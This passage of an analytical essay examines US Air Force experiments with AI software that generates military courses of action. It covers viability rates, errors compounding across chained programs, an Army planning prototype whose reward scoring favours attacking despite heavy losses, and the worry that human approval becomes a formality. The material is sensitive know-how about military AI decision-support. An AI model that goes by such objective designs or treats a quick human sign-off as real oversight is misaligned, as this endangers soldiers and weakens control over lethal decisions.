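"Viable" is also a low bar. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told DVIDS that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not finished. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people had to add it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Such announcements might not show whether a program would again choose infrared-guided weapons under cloud. According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one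 of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

The Air Force has reported the speed, number and viability of the options, but its published accounts of DASH-3 don't include how often people selected a non-viable plan, how long they spent checking, or what they understood about the plan they chose. Some of this information may exist. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* mentions that researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2, but gives no results for workload.

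Without those figures, the final decisions could be much better or much worse than the plans on the list. Suppose crews had rejected one in five of the best system's plans, regardless of quality, and written their own with the usual 48% success. The share of viable plans would have fallen from 97% to about 87% because crews under-used the system. Crews who rejected only the faulty plans would have done better than the software. Nguyen's description suggests a mixture of the two, in which people edit a machine-made plan and could either repair a fault or introduce one.

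### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a two-week experiment called MASH, short for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One program recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support each match needed. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes how members of the Air Force and Space Force looked for weaknesses in the software's reasoning and reported them to programmers sitting directly behind. About 100 people took part, according to *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, a report in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim.

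Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could now complete five or six assignments in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one participant's estimate, and his team had a week's practice by then. Ohlund says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis is still under way but early trends resemble the previous results. Neither account includes a viability rate.

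That rate would be especially valuable for MASH because faults can build up along a chain of programs. If each of three programs is right 97% of the time and their faults are independent, all three are right 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, all three are right 73% of the time. The program that adds support works from the ranked matches it receives, so if an unsuitable weapon is near the top of that list, the program can give it well-chosen tankers and escorts and include it in a course of action. People might catch the mistake between steps, but they have less chance if they see only the finished plan.

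The next DASH, in July 2026, had a crew led by a member of the Space Force and a scenario in which the rules of engagement could change partway through. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental resources. Henley gives no figures for workload, viability or selection. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people must weigh trade-offs. Counting viable plans will be a poorer measure of success on such problems, because a viable plan can still sacrifice something the commander cares about more.

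*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army prototype that searches for a good plan by simulating an infantry attack many times. The program gains 0.45 points for each enemy soldier killed and 5 more for destroying the enemy unit, and loses 0.50 for each friendly soldier killed. With ten soldiers on each side, and ignoring the small rewards for movement, destroying the enemy without losses scores 9.5. Destroying it while losing nine soldiers scores 5, and never attacking scores about 0. A squad leader who saw only the recommended route wouldn't know that the program gives a higher score to destroying the enemy with nine of ten soldiers lost than to not attacking. Corbett plans to study how the system affects leaders' mental effort and time, but hasn't yet done so.

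Other military systems may have better evidence behind them, but outsiders can't easily find out. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, say that security restrictions and limited disclosure make it hard to judge how mature these systems are.

### Why the Air Force wants more options

Ohlund argues that exploring many courses of action keeps options open as a situation develops, even though the force will carry out only some of them. If a storm closes a bomber's northern approach, the staff may already have a southern one. Somebody would have to recheck the southern plan, though, since the storm may also have grounded the refuelling aircraft it depends on.

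Machines can also suggest options people wouldn't have considered. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. This is the strongest part of the Air Force's case, and it resembles Brill's argument for showing planners very different alternatives. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Frost similarly says the software lets battle managers consider more options faster. She also expects human-machine teams to outperform any person or machine working alone, but the published DASH figures don't yet show this.

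However, Mucheberger also said he lacks the training to make full use of other services' systems. He would therefore find it hardest to spot a fault in the kind of option he most needs a machine to suggest. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who is responsible for the Air Force's battle-management programmes, said at a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that people can second-guess AI in narrow uses because they still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. DASH-3 tested the opposite situation, in which the operators had little experience of the problems. The software could therefore help them most where they were least able to judge its output.

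One remedy is to have a specialist in each field check the options from that field. Another is to show what specifically is uncertain about a plan, which helped students reject wrong plans in the first base-defence experiment with unmanned vehicles. Both remedies take up some of the time the software saves.

### When approval is only a formality

Air Force officers insist that a person will always make the final decision. Critics reply that this person may have too little time or information to do so. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026, where the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene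 before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

Mysyshyn was discussing military targeting in general, not DASH, and she presented no measurements of how people check courses of action. But her concern fits one of the roles the Air Force has in mind. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund explains that a human *in* the loop helps create the decision. With a human *on* the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts, prioritises and sequences them, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". That person could reject a plan but might not know what the computer had left out.

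How much a staff's approval of a plan means depends largely on how the staff uses the time the computer saves. By Sochia's account, his team completed five or six assignments in an hour, when it could have spent that hour examining one far more thoroughly than before. That left 10 to 12 minutes for each, which may be enough for a real check. At twenty an hour, each would get three minutes, and a commander under fire may want the next plan even sooner. Some of the pressure to move quickly comes from the enemy, so ordering a staff to take more care won't necessarily remove it.

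The law offers limited help. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a program that only recommends plans may not count as a weapon. A bill announced in July 2026 would forbid intentionally lethal strikes by AI-enabled weapons without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Unless the bill defines those terms more strictly, an officer might satisfy it by glancing at a plan for a few seconds before approving it.

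Using AI may also erode military skills over time. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These include the skills a battle manager needs to notice that a plan for a cloudy day uses an infrared-guided weapon.
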